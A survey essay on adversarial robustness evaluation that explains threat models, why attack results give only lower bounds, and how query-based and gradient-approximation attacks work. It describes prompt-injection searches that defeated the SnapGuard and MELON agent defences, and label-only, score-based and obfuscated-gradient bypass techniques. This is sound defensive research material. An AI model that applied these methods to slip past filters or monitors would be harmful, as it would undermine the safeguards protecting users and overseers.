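# Adaptive attackers and worst-case robustness: what hardening evidence can and cannot establish

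## Robustness claims and the attackers they are about

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working as its developers intend while someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. Early research concerned spam filters and image classifiers, but much of the work now concerns language models and agents, which are programs that use a language model to click, type and send messages on a user's behalf. Developers protect these systems with extra training, a filter in front of the model, added instructions, or rules that separate software enforces. They usually test such a defence by attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed. That count covers only the attacks they ran, whereas a claim of robustness also covers the attacks that future attackers will choose.

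SnapGuard, a filter for browser agents, inspects a screenshot of each web page and raises an alarm if the page seems to contain instructions planted by an attacker. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first tested it on pop-ups from an older benchmark, VPI-Bench. With no defence, the agent completed the attacker's task in 35.1% of 171 runs; with SnapGuard, it did so in 0.0%. They then wrote a new fixed set of pages whose pop-ups look like ordinary sign-in or verification notices and whose harmful link does not show in the screenshot. Attacks on these pages succeeded in 15.9% of runs with SnapGuard and 89.3% without it. Finally, they gave an attacking language model a plain-language description of SnapGuard and up to ten tries per page, showing it SnapGuard's report after each try. The attack success rate against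 SnapGuard rose to 80.6%.

The 0.0% established very little about an attacker who has read SnapGuard's description. Still, the gap between 0.0% and 80.6% overstates the effect of reading it, because the two figures come from different pages and some of the difference is due to better disguise. The fair comparison is between 15.9% and 80.6%, where the website, the user's task and the harmful link stayed the same and only the wording and background changed. Even the 15.9% owed little to SnapGuard recognizing malice. Zhang and colleagues traced nearly all the alarms to a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, which these screenshots happened to trigger because they had plain borders. An attacker who knows about the check has no reason to keep those borders.

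### Kinds of attack, and what counts as success

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), an adversarial example is a changed version x′ of a natural input x that is close to x but that the classifier gets wrong. The standard case is a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

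A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give its user help that the developers want it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent reads, and these turn the agent against its user's intent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, whereas an agent under prompt injection still has a legitimate task to finish. A defence that stops injections by dropping the task therefore still fails the user.

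Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of targets, on which a stated attack succeeds. The rate depends heavily on what the tester counts as success. On the VPI-Bench pages, the undefended agent tried to follow the planted instruction in 98.8% of runs and completed it in 35.1%. The choice of denominator can matter even more. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran a public contest against several prompt-injection defences. One was MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the same actions appear again. Against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded. Yet participants broke all 29 scenarios that the contest shared with an automated attack. The first figure counts attempts and the second counts targets, and a reader who sees only "attack success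 rate" cannot tell which is meant.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Nearly every recent paper on defences mentions adaptive attackers, but "adaptive" has two meanings. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use it for an attacker who adapts to what the defender has done, and Tramèr and colleagues use it for attacks built to target a given defence. Such attacks are defence-aware but need not involve trial and error against the target. He and colleagues use the word for an attacker who watches how the agent behaves and revises the injection in response, which makes the attack query-adaptive. Their "static" attacker writes the injection in advance and never queries the target, but knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. The "non-adaptive" attacker of Zhang and colleagues does not know the defence at all.

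An attack can have either property without the other:

| Knows the defence? | Chooses queries from the target's replies? | Attack | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Fixed injection template against MELON | 23% | Nasr and colleagues |
| No | Yes | Automated search against MELON, without a description of it | 76% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Yes | Yes | Automated search against MELON, with full knowledge of its design | 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
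| Yes | No | Pages built against SnapGuard on one agent, reused on another | 91.3% | Zhang and colleagues |

The MELON rows all concern the same model, Llama-3.3 70B, so they can be compared. Most of the rise came from learning by trial, and knowledge of the design added another 19 points. In the separate SnapGuard test, Zhang and colleagues took 149 pages that had already worked on an agent running Qwen3-VL-8B and showed them to an agent running Gemma-4-12B, with SnapGuard still in place and no further search. Using only pages that had already worked inflates the rate, and the attacker had seen SnapGuard's reports while building them. But the attacker never queried the second agent, and SnapGuard gave that agent no protection, since the pages succeeded 91.3% of the time both with and without the filter.

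Some papers distinguish attackers more finely by what they know about the defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, distinguishes an attacker unaware of any defence, one who knows that some prompt-level defence is active, and one who knows the exact rewriting rule. Its experiments use fixed attacks, and it limits its claims to match that evidence, stating that these attacks test the defence only against the unaware attacker and claiming no robustness against the one who knows the rule.

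### Three quantities behind the word "robust"

Suppose f(x) is the probability that a defended system fails on input x, meaning that the attacker gets what he wants. For a system with no randomness, f(x) is either 0 or 1. The simplest quantity is the average failure over some distribution D of inputs:

avg(D) = E[f(x)], with x drawn at random from D.

Testers can estimate it by sampling, and a few hundred or a few thousand draws are often enough. Ordinary accuracy figures and success rates on a fixed list of attacks are both estimates of this kind, with the list standing in for D in the second case.

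The worst failure over a permitted set S of inputs is

worst(S) = max f(x), over every x in S.

Sampling is of little use here. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, so the system will almost certainly look identical to one that never fails. Its average failure is 0.000000001 and its worst failure is 1. Research on image classifiers often combines the two ideas, averaging over natural images but taking the worst permitted change to each:

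E[ max L(x′, y) ], where the maximum runs over all x′ within distance ε of x.

Here y is the correct label and L measures how badly the classifier does on x′. Trying every permitted change would give the exact maximum, but there are far too many to try, so researchers approximate it by running attacks.

Neither quantity mentions how hard it is to find the bad input, which matters a good deal to anyone deploying a system. The third does:

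adv(K, q, t) = sup Pr[A succeeds], over all attackers A with access K, at most q queries and computing time at most t.

"Sup" means the highest value that any attacker in the class reaches or approaches. The form comes from cryptography where, as Nasr and colleagues note, security definitions typically cover all possible attackers within stated computational limits. *SoK* (2024), a study of what attackers of machine-learning models may know, treats adversarial examples as a security game in the same tradition. For the system that fails one time in a billion, an attacker limited to q random guesses succeeds with a probability of about q in a billion. An attacker who can work out from the model's parameters where the failure lies may need only one query.

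The possible attacking programs include one with a working attack written in from the start. Against a single fixed system, that program succeeds with its first query if any permitted input works, so the third quantity would be the same as the second. Fixing the attacker's program before randomly drawing the system avoids this problem. The draw covers the system's secret keys, its random choices and even the random seed of its training run, and the probability is taken over this draw. The program may be tailored to the defence's method and may receive whatever the access K allows, up to and including the finished model's parameters, but it has to find the attack itself.

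### Why running an attack never gives an upper limit

adv(K, q, t) is the highest success probability of any attack within given limits on access, queries and time. An attack that a tester runs within those limits therefore cannot have a higher success probability. Testing it estimates its success probability, with some sampling error, and so gives an estimated lower bound on adv. The same is true if the tester runs fifty attacks and reports the best. These results give no upper bound, because another attack within the same limits could succeed every time even if every tested attack always fails.

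With SnapGuard, for example, an attacker who knows the filter and has ten tries could always have submitted the default page, and the search did begin with it. Both 15.9% and 80.6% are therefore lower estimates of the success rate this attacker can achieve, and they differ only in how hard someone searched. The true rate lies somewhere from about 80.6% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues say that their rates "are not upper bounds on achievable attack success". Carlini and colleagues make the equivalent point about robustness. They tell authors to run adaptive attacks to obtain an upper bound on it, because a system is at most as robust as the best attack so far has shown.

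### What a threat model has to state

Each of these quantities is defined only for a specified attacker. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, permitted inputs and budget. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. In the SnapGuard test, the attacker's goal was to make the agent type into a fake sign-in form, grant a permission or request a file before any alarm. The attacker knew the filter's mechanism but had no access to its weights. In each of ten tries, the attacker could change a pop-up's text, up to eight words of title and forty of body, and choose between a few backgrounds. Pixel-level changes were not allowed, so the results do not cover an attacker who makes them.

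The inputs that a robustness claim allows an attacker deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Gilmer and colleagues complain that much work on image classifiers allows only tiny changes to a given picture, though few real attackers have any reason to limit themselves this way. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because his viewers want to see the match and will tolerate a worse picture. Robustness to imperceptible changes does not protect against him. Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-change model fits real threats poorly, but defend it as a well-defined place to start, since a system that fails even there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. That seems right, but it supports using the small-change model only to reject defences, not to approve them.

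Access comes in levels. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three:

- white-box, where the attacker sees the model's parameters and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input alter the output;
- black-box with scores, where the attacker sees only replies, but each comes with numbers such as the probabilities the model assigned;
- black-box with output only, where the attacker sees just the text or the label.

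*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal to an attacker or withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, the randomness at test time, and the kind of output a query returns.

If a developer tests a filter with its confidence scores hidden and then ships a version that displays them, a robustness claim based on that test no longer applies, even though the filter is the same. The scores let an attacker tell which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues observe that when the attacker sees only a yes or no, the search has no measure of progress and becomes essentially random.

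An attack's measured success rate also depends on the query budget. An attack that succeeds independently one time in a million has a 0.01% chance of working within 100 queries and a 63% chance within a million. Real attacks are less regular, but the budget affects them too. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, automated search with up to 800 queries broke the MELON defence on GPT-5 Mini in 71% of cases, and the median successful search needed 110 queries. A limit of 100 would have reduced the success rate to about 36% at most, with no change to the defence.

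A robustness claim should also state the attacker's computing time, though security researchers give differences in it less weight than one might expect. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds rather than one. Nasr and colleagues say much the same of any defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day. Cryptography also relies on the amount of computation an attack requires, but that amount is beyond any attacker's means.

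Giving an attacker more access, queries or time can raise adv(K, q, t) but never lower it, since the attacker can ignore the extra resources. An upper limit that holds for a white-box attacker with a million queries therefore also holds for a black-box attacker with a hundred, but a limit established only for the black-box attacker may not hold for the white-box one.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the order of moves

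Security engineers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, named for Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883, that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow a secret, such as a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness at each query is also acceptable if the attacker knows its distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output is not an acceptable secret, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

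A threat model may realistically limit an attacker's access to a model, but it should not rely on the attacker being unaware of the defence. This may seem too pessimistic, since many real attackers have never read a machine-learning paper, and Gilmer and colleagues want threat models to start from attackers who plausibly exist. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose attackers cannot reach the model calls for a different evaluation from one meant to find the worst case, but they see no justification for studying an attacker unaware of the defence. These positions are compatible because a company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and limit queries, possibly for years, but cannot count on keeping its method secret when employees, customers and published papers all describe it. Secrecy may also offer little protection while it lasts, since the search that used no knowledge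 of MELON still succeeded 76% of the time.

Kerckhoffs's principle also implies that the defender moves first and the attacker responds. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker must instead commit to a method before seeing the defence, that method amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, calls this case easy for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues show what a defender can do about attacks it already has. After they trained another filter, WARD, on their attack pages, the success rate of the fixed attacks against the browser agent fell from 87.0% to 0%, but the retrained filter also raised alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1.1%.

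Let p(A, F) be the success probability of attacker A against defence F. Then

max over A of min over F of p(A, F) ≤ min over F of max over A of p(A, F).

An attacker never does worse by choosing an attack after the defender has committed to a defence than by choosing first. In a test against a fixed list of attacks published before the defence existed, the attacker has moved first. In deployment the attacker mostly moves second, since anyone can study a released system for as long as it stays in use. Defenders can respond with patches, and Gilmer and colleagues allow for games that repeat in this way. But between patches the attacker has the last move, and a claim about a particular version of a system has to hold during that time.

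### What a security proof asserts

Running attacks can only raise the lower bound on adv(K, q, t). A security proof gives an upper bound by showing that, under certain assumptions, every attacker in a defined class succeeds with probability at most ε. It covers attacks nobody has thought of yet because the argument doesn't rely on a list of attacks. Cryptographers often take the class to be all attackers whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length, and they assume that a certain mathematical problem is hard. The bound applies in practice only if the real attacker belongs to the class, the goal in the theorem is the harm people care about, and the assumptions hold. The proofs available for neural networks are narrower. Carlini and colleagues note that they generally cover only small changes to specific examples, leaving open what happens on other inputs.

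## How an attacker learns from a model's replies

When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, an automated search did far better than a fixed injection, even without information about the defence's design. The search made many more attempts, and it also used the result of each one to choose the next. A toy filter shows the effect of each advantage separately.

Suppose a filter scores every message for suspicion from 0 to 1 and blocks any message that scores above a hidden threshold t. An attacker can write a message with any score he chooses, and he wants to get as close to t as possible without being blocked. He starts at 0.5. If the filter blocks the message, t lies below 0.5 and he tries 0.25 next; if the message gets through, he tries 0.75. Each reply halves the range in which t can lie, so after 10 queries he knows t to within 1/1,024. An attacker who has to write all his queries before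 seeing any replies can do no better than space them evenly. With 10 queries, he narrows t to a range of 1/11, and he would need 1,023 to match the adaptive attacker.

Ten yes-or-no replies can form 1,024 patterns, but a fixed list of ten queries can produce only 11 of them, because the filter passes everything up to some level and blocks everything above it. An adaptive attacker who always queries the middle of the remaining range can receive any of the 1,024.

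Replies don't always help this much. If the attacker has to find one password among 1,024, each "wrong" rules out only the password he just tried, so he needs about 512 guesses on average whether or not he uses the replies to choose his next guess. Adaptive search helps when the reply to one input gives information about other inputs. Most classifiers are more like the threshold example than the password example, because they tend to give similar scores to similar inputs.

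Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, measured how much an attacker gains by learning from a spam filter's replies. They trained a small neural network on 3,500 emails, each described by 55 numbers, and let the attacker change those numbers by a total of 10. Each query returned a class and a confidence score. Random search, which ignored the scores, needed over 400 queries on average to get a spam email through. Bayesian optimization needed an average of 16. It updates a statistical model of the filter after each reply, then queries the point that looks most promising or least explored. If anything, this comparison understates the gap, because Suya and colleagues counted any optimization run that failed within 50 queries as having taken 500. However, their attacker edited the numbers directly and did not have to write an email that matched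 them.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

The image classifier Inception-v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. A white-box attacker can use the model's parameters to compute the gradient of a label's score with respect to all of these numbers. A black-box attacker who sees scores could estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time and observing the score, but this would take more than 268,000 queries for a single gradient.

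Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudged all the numbers at once in random directions, using a general technique called natural evolution strategies. Let P(y | x) be the score that the classifier gives label y on image x. The estimated gradient is

g = (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(y | x + σuᵢ) − P(y | x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to n.

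Each uᵢ is a list of random draws from a normal distribution, one for every number in the image, and σ sets the size of the nudge. The estimate weights each direction positively if it raises the score and negatively if it lowers it. Subtracting the score of the opposite nudge removes what the two scores share, which would otherwise obscure the small difference between them. The estimate takes 2n queries.

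Take an image with only two pixel values. Suppose that near the current image the score of the label the attacker wants is 0.20 + 0.3a − 0.1b, where a and b are the changes to the two values. The true gradient is then (0.3, −0.1), which the attacker does not know. He sets σ = 0.1 and, to keep the sums easy, happens to draw the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1):

| Direction u | Score at x + σu | Score at x − σu | Difference |
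|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| (1, −1) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The formula gives

g = [0.04 × (1, 1) + 0.08 × (1, −1)] / (2 × 2 × 0.1) = (0.12, −0.04) / 0.4 = (0.3, −0.1).

In this example, four queries recover the gradient exactly. Real random draws would recover it only roughly, and a real classifier's score is not linear.

The attacker then moves every value up or down by a small fixed amount, depending on the sign of its entry in g. Here he would raise the first value by, say, 0.05 and lower the second by the same amount, which raises the score from 0.20 to 0.22. If any value is now more than a permitted distance ε from its original, he brings it back within that limit. He then estimates a new gradient and repeats the process. Each estimate is crude because he tries far fewer random directions than the picture's 268,203 values, but it is good enough if most steps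 raise the score.

Ilyas and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, assigning each a wrong label at random and allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.05. The attack made the model return the assigned label for 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries. Earlier black-box methods had needed on the order of millions of queries. They also used a variant of the attack to fool Google's commercial image-labelling service, which returned scores for only a few labels.

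The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on which inputs the threat model allows. In *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2018) dropped the requirement that the image resemble any photograph, because someone trying to unlock a face-recognition system may not care what the picture looks like. They started from a plain grey image, estimated the gradient for a small patch and tiled the patch across the picture. The attack always reached its chosen label on Inception-v3, using 1,701 queries on average. Tiling also reduced the number of queries, since it leaves far fewer values to search, so the low count is not due to the looser requirement alone.

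### Following the decision boundary with labels alone

If the classifier returns only a label, a small nudge usually changes nothing and the formula above gives zero. Ilyas and colleagues found a way to buy the missing score with extra queries. They started from an image that already had the wanted label, added random noise to it many times, and counted how often the label survived. An image deep inside the label's region keeps its label under most noise, whereas one near the edge often loses it, so the share of surviving labels can stand in for a score. The price was high:

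| What each reply contains | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge had already introduced an attack that needs no stand-in score, the Boundary Attack, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts with an image that the classifier gets wrong, however different it looks from the original photograph; random noise usually works. The attack then moves this image toward the original while keeping it on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. At each step, it makes a random sideways change that keeps the distance to the original the same, and checks the label. If the classifier is still wrong, the attack moves the image slightly closer to the original and checks again. It discards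 any change that makes the classifier right.

The attack also uses the labels to set its step size. Close up, the boundary looks flat, so about half of short sideways moves should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the boundary's curve, and the attack shortens them. It stops when it can no longer get closer to the original input.

The Boundary Attack finds images that differ from the originals about as little as those of the best white-box attacks, but it needs far more computation. On the classifier ResNet-50 it used an average of 1.2 million queries before it stopped, whereas DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 44 passes through the network. An attacker content with changes too small for people to notice can stop much earlier. A query count therefore means little without the allowed size of change, and published counts for the same attack differ widely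 partly for this reason. Du and colleagues cite 400,000 queries for the Boundary Attack on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, yet in a later comparison it produced many barely changed CIFAR-10 images within 20,000.

That later comparison was by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. The Boundary Attack learns nothing from a discarded move except that it failed. HopSkipJump uses the failures too, in a cycle of three steps:

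1. It takes the current misclassified image and the original and repeatedly tests the midpoint between them until it lands almost exactly on the boundary. This is the halving search from the toy filter, applied to images.
2. At the boundary it tries B small random moves of length δ and computes v = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ. Here φ is +1 if the classifier gets the moved image wrong and −1 if it gets it right. Moves into the wrong region count for their direction and moves out of it count against, so v points roughly away from the boundary, into the region where the classifier errs.
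3. It moves the image along v, halving the length of the move until the classifier is still wrong at the new point, and returns to the first step.

The second step works only near the boundary. Far inside the wrong region, every φ is +1, so the average of many random directions is near zero regardless of where the boundary is. Near the boundary, each query gives one bit about one direction, whereas a score would also show how much that direction matters. HopSkipJump uses 100 random moves in its first cycle and more in later cycles.

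With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump kept about 70% of its altered images within 8/255 of the original at every pixel. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that. Chen and colleagues also found that 5,000 to 10,000 queries were enough to force a chosen wrong label on CIFAR-10 with changes about as small as those of strong white-box attacks. On the larger ImageNet photographs, 25,000 queries were not enough.

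Label-only attacks also get past defences that merely interfere with gradients. Defensive distillation, a method of training classifiers, had cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. It made the gradient useless to an attacker but didn't move the classifier's decision boundary much. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on a distilled classifier of handwritten digits, the attack needed only slightly larger changes than on an ordinary one, with a median squared change of 0.0042 against 0.0036.

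### Query counts in 2026

The standard score-based attack is now Square Attack, which adds square patches of noise at random and keeps those that help, without estimating a gradient. A patch usually counts as helpful if it lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses this measure and counts an attack as successful when the margin is negative.

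*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports that Square Attack fooled Inception-v3 on 99.6% of images, with a median of 31 queries and an average of 221. Against a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, the median was 102 and the average 204. Only part of the drop from 11,550 queries reflects better methods, because Ilyas and colleagues required a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error.

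The hardest 5% of images took Square Attack an average of 2,779 queries and accounted for roughly three-fifths of all queries. Because of the gap between 31 and 221, a query limit set at the overall average would leave most images exposed while protecting a few very well.

Attackers who see only labels still need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best attacks that use scores, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026). HopSkipJump is still one of the standard label-only attacks that researchers compare new ones against, as in *Contract And Conquer* (2026), although other attacks now do better against transformers. These counts come from existing attacks, and a better attack might need fewer queries.

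### Searching over text

Attacks on language models use the same kind of loop. The attacker generates a batch of candidate inputs, scores each one by the target's reply, selects the best, and updates the candidate generator so that the next batch resembles them. The Boundary Attack follows this loop, using random noise to generate candidates and the target's label as the score. For text, another language model might generate the candidates, and a third might score how close each reply came to the attacker's goal.

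Text is harder to search than images because an attacker can't change it in small steps. He can change a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 and expect the score to change a little, but he can't replace a token (a word or piece of a word) with one that is 1% different, and any replacement may change or destroy the sentence's meaning. Even a white-box attacker faces this problem, because a gradient may point toward a mixture of tokens that nobody can type. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain the difficulty, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, and there are vastly more possible images.

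The replies are also harder to use. Two refusals can look identical even though one of the prompts came much closer to working. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time, and the model that grades the replies also makes mistakes. An image attack can keep its changes within a set limit by simple arithmetic, but an attacker who rewords a request has to check that the new version still asks for what he wanted, because an answer to a prompt that has become harmless is not a success.

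However, a language model that generates proposals can rewrite a whole passage while keeping its meaning, so it can explore far more of the possible text than random token swaps can. The searches that beat SnapGuard and MELON succeeded with a modest number of queries and without anything like a gradient. The difficulty of searching through text in small steps is therefore weak evidence that a language model is hard to attack.

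### Random choices that replies reveal

A defender may hope to hinder this kind of learning by randomizing, for instance by assigning each user one of several filters at random. Whether that works depends on what the attacker sees before committing to a move. Computer scientists have studied this question for online algorithms, which must act on each request before seeing the next. They distinguish an adversary who fixes the sequence of requests in advance from an adaptive one, who sees each decision before choosing the next request.

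*Online Interval Selection with Binary Predictions* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which the difference is total. An algorithm receives requests to reserve a single resource for intervals of time, and it earns the combined length of the reservations it holds at the end. It cannot hold overlapping reservations or recover a request it has rejected. Each request comes with a prediction, possibly wrong, of whether it belongs to the best final selection. The Naive algorithm accepts only requests predicted to belong to it. The LR algorithm ignores the predictions and always earns at least 1/4.24 of the best possible total.

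Now suppose a program tosses a fair coin once, at the start, and runs Naive or LR accordingly. On any sequence fixed in advance, its expected earnings are at least half of LR's guarantee, or about 1/8.5 of the best possible. An adaptive adversary can destroy this guarantee with two requests, both carrying negative predictions:

- He asks for one hour. LR accepts and Naive refuses, so the decision reveals the coin.
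- If the program accepted, he stops. The program has earned 1, which is also the best possible total.
- If the program refused, he asks for a separate interval of H hours. Naive refuses that as well and earns nothing, while the best possible total is 1 + H.

The program's expected earnings are 0.5, and the expected best total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + H) = 1 + H/2. With H = 1,000, the program earns about a thousandth of the expected best total, and raising H makes that fraction arbitrarily small. If the adversary had to submit the same two requests as a fixed sequence, LR would accept both, and the program would earn half the best total on average.

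The adversary learns the result of the coin flip from the first decision, then makes a large request only when Naive is running. The filters assigned to users have the same weakness if each misses different attacks and an early reply reveals which filter is in place. The analogy is loose in one respect, since Han's adversary also decides when the sequence ends and wins by lowering an average, whereas an attacker on an AI system usually needs only one success.

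Drawing a new filter at random for every query prevents an attacker from using one reply to identify the filter that will judge the next input, but the attacker can still submit the same input repeatedly. If an input gets past one of two equally likely filters, five tries give a 97% chance of at least one success. An older theorem, which Han credits to Ben-David and colleagues, shows a related limit for online algorithms. When an adversary adapts to the algorithm's earlier choices, and the algorithm's result is compared with the best possible in hindsight, randomness cannot improve on the best worst-case ratio achievable without it. Random choices help when replies do not reveal them, as with a well-designed cryptographic key.

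### Giving away less in each reply

The simplest way to slow an attacker down is to withhold scores. In the 2018 tests, showing only the top score multiplied the median number of queries by about 4, and showing no score multiplied it by more than 200. In 2026, attacks need dozens of queries with scores and thousands with labels alone. The ratio is still around 100, but both numbers have fallen. Ilyas and colleagues mention a commercial image filter that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, their median attack would have cost under $30 with full scores and about $6,500 with labels alone. A label-only attack that needs 5,000 queries would cost about $12.

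Rounding the scores gives limited protection because the attacker can respond with larger nudges. In the two-pixel example, all four scores round to 0.2, so his estimate of the gradient becomes zero. If he raises σ from 0.1 to 0.5, the scores become 0.3 and 0.1 in one direction and 0.4 and 0.0 in the other. Rounding leaves these unchanged, and the formula again gives (0.3, −0.1). On a real classifier, scores do not change in a straight line over that distance, so such large nudges would give a poorer estimate and the attacker would need more queries.

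Developers can also add randomness to the scores. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies a classifier's raw scores by a random factor, which makes the scores in different replies harder to compare. A positive factor doesn't change the order of the scores, so ordinary users and label-only attackers still get the same label they would without the defence. *Random Logit Scaling* claims protection only against attacks that use scores. This limit matters because an attacker who finds the scores unhelpful can ignore them and search using labels alone, though that takes more queries.

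Ideally, every failed attempt would look the same to the attacker, as it does with the password. Image classifiers fall short because an attacker can start from a picture the classifier already gets wrong and learn from labels on both sides of the boundary. A language model that explains its refusals, or a filter that reports what triggered it, reveals more than it has to. But no developer can hide whether an attempt worked, because a user who gets the answer knows that it did. A provider can also look for the similar queries that an attacker's search produces. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports detecting attacks on ImageNet classifiers within 45 queries on average, but Square Attack would often have finished by then.

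An attacker who gets no useful replies from the target can still get them from another model. He can train or download a substitute, search against it without limit and submit only the finished result. Brendel and colleagues note that images built against several substitutes at once had fooled an unseen classifier up to 100% of the time in some settings. They also note that the approach needs a suitable substitute and that training on such images had proved a strong defence against it. The pages built against SnapGuard on one agent and reused on another are an example of the same kind of transfer.

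## Designing a test that adapts to the defence

HopSkipJump and Square Attack run the same way against any image classifier, whatever defence protects it. A tester who has read a defence's design can instead aim at the part that does the defending. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues set out how they build such attacks. A graph neural network classifies each item in a network partly by looking at its neighbours, for example guessing a scientific paper's topic from the papers it cites. The attacker adds or removes a limited number of links. One defence, Jaccard-GCN, first deletes every link between items whose features have little in common, because earlier attacks tended to add links of that kind. A test of it takes five steps:

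1. State what the defence relies on. Jaccard-GCN relies on attackers linking dissimilar items, which earlier attacks did but no attack has to do.
2. Choose an attack aimed at that. Here the attacker searches only among links that the filter will keep.
3. Give the attack a sufficient budget and tune it. Mujkanovic and colleagues start with a cheap attack that needs a single gradient, so that they can try out ideas quickly, and then move to stronger attacks that take many steps.
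4. Run the attack on the same model without the defence. If it fails there too, its failure against the defence means nothing.
5. Check the successes by hand, on the complete defence. While searching, the attacker may switch off or replace components that get in his way, but the final count has to come from the intact system.

A test that skips the undefended model can make any defence look perfect. Nasr and colleagues tried a fixed injection template from AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, on GPT-5 Mini, and it never succeeded, either with no defence or with any of seven defences in place. A developer who used the template only on that model could have reported an attack success rate of 0% for all seven defences, although an automated search succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

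### Obfuscated gradients

A white-box attacker usually follows the gradient to find inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the attacker finds none, there may be none nearby, or the gradient may have pointed in the wrong direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* concerns defences whose design makes the gradient useless. Such a defence scores well against gradient attacks even though inputs that fool it still exist.

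Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. Near some image, the score of the correct label is 0.9 − 0.8r, where r is the rounded value of one pixel. If the pixel is at 0.32, r is 0.3 and the score is 0.66. Moving the pixel to 0.31 or 0.33 leaves r at 0.3, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show a gradient attack which way to move the pixel. The attacker can compute the score with the real rounding but compute the gradient as if rounding left the pixel unchanged. The gradient is then −0.8, so the attacker raises the pixel to lower the score. At 0.37, r becomes 0.4 and the score falls to 0.58.

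This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It works for any awkward component that the attacker can approximate with a smooth function. The attacker uses the approximation only to compute the gradient. Against some defences, using the approximation to compute the score as well made the attack many times weaker or completely ineffective.

Thermometer encoding, one of nine defences in the 2018 tests, resembles the rounding example. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its developers combined it with training on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The attack cut this to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding. The same kind of training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool.

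Random choices spoil the gradient in another way. One defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random before classifying it. An attack image built from the gradient for one random version often fails on the next. The attacker can instead average the gradient over many random versions, so that the parts specific to any one version largely cancel out. This technique is called Expectation over Transformation. The defence's developers had dismissed an attack over the wider range of random choices as computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left the classifier 32.8% accurate. The averaged attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though it counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries.

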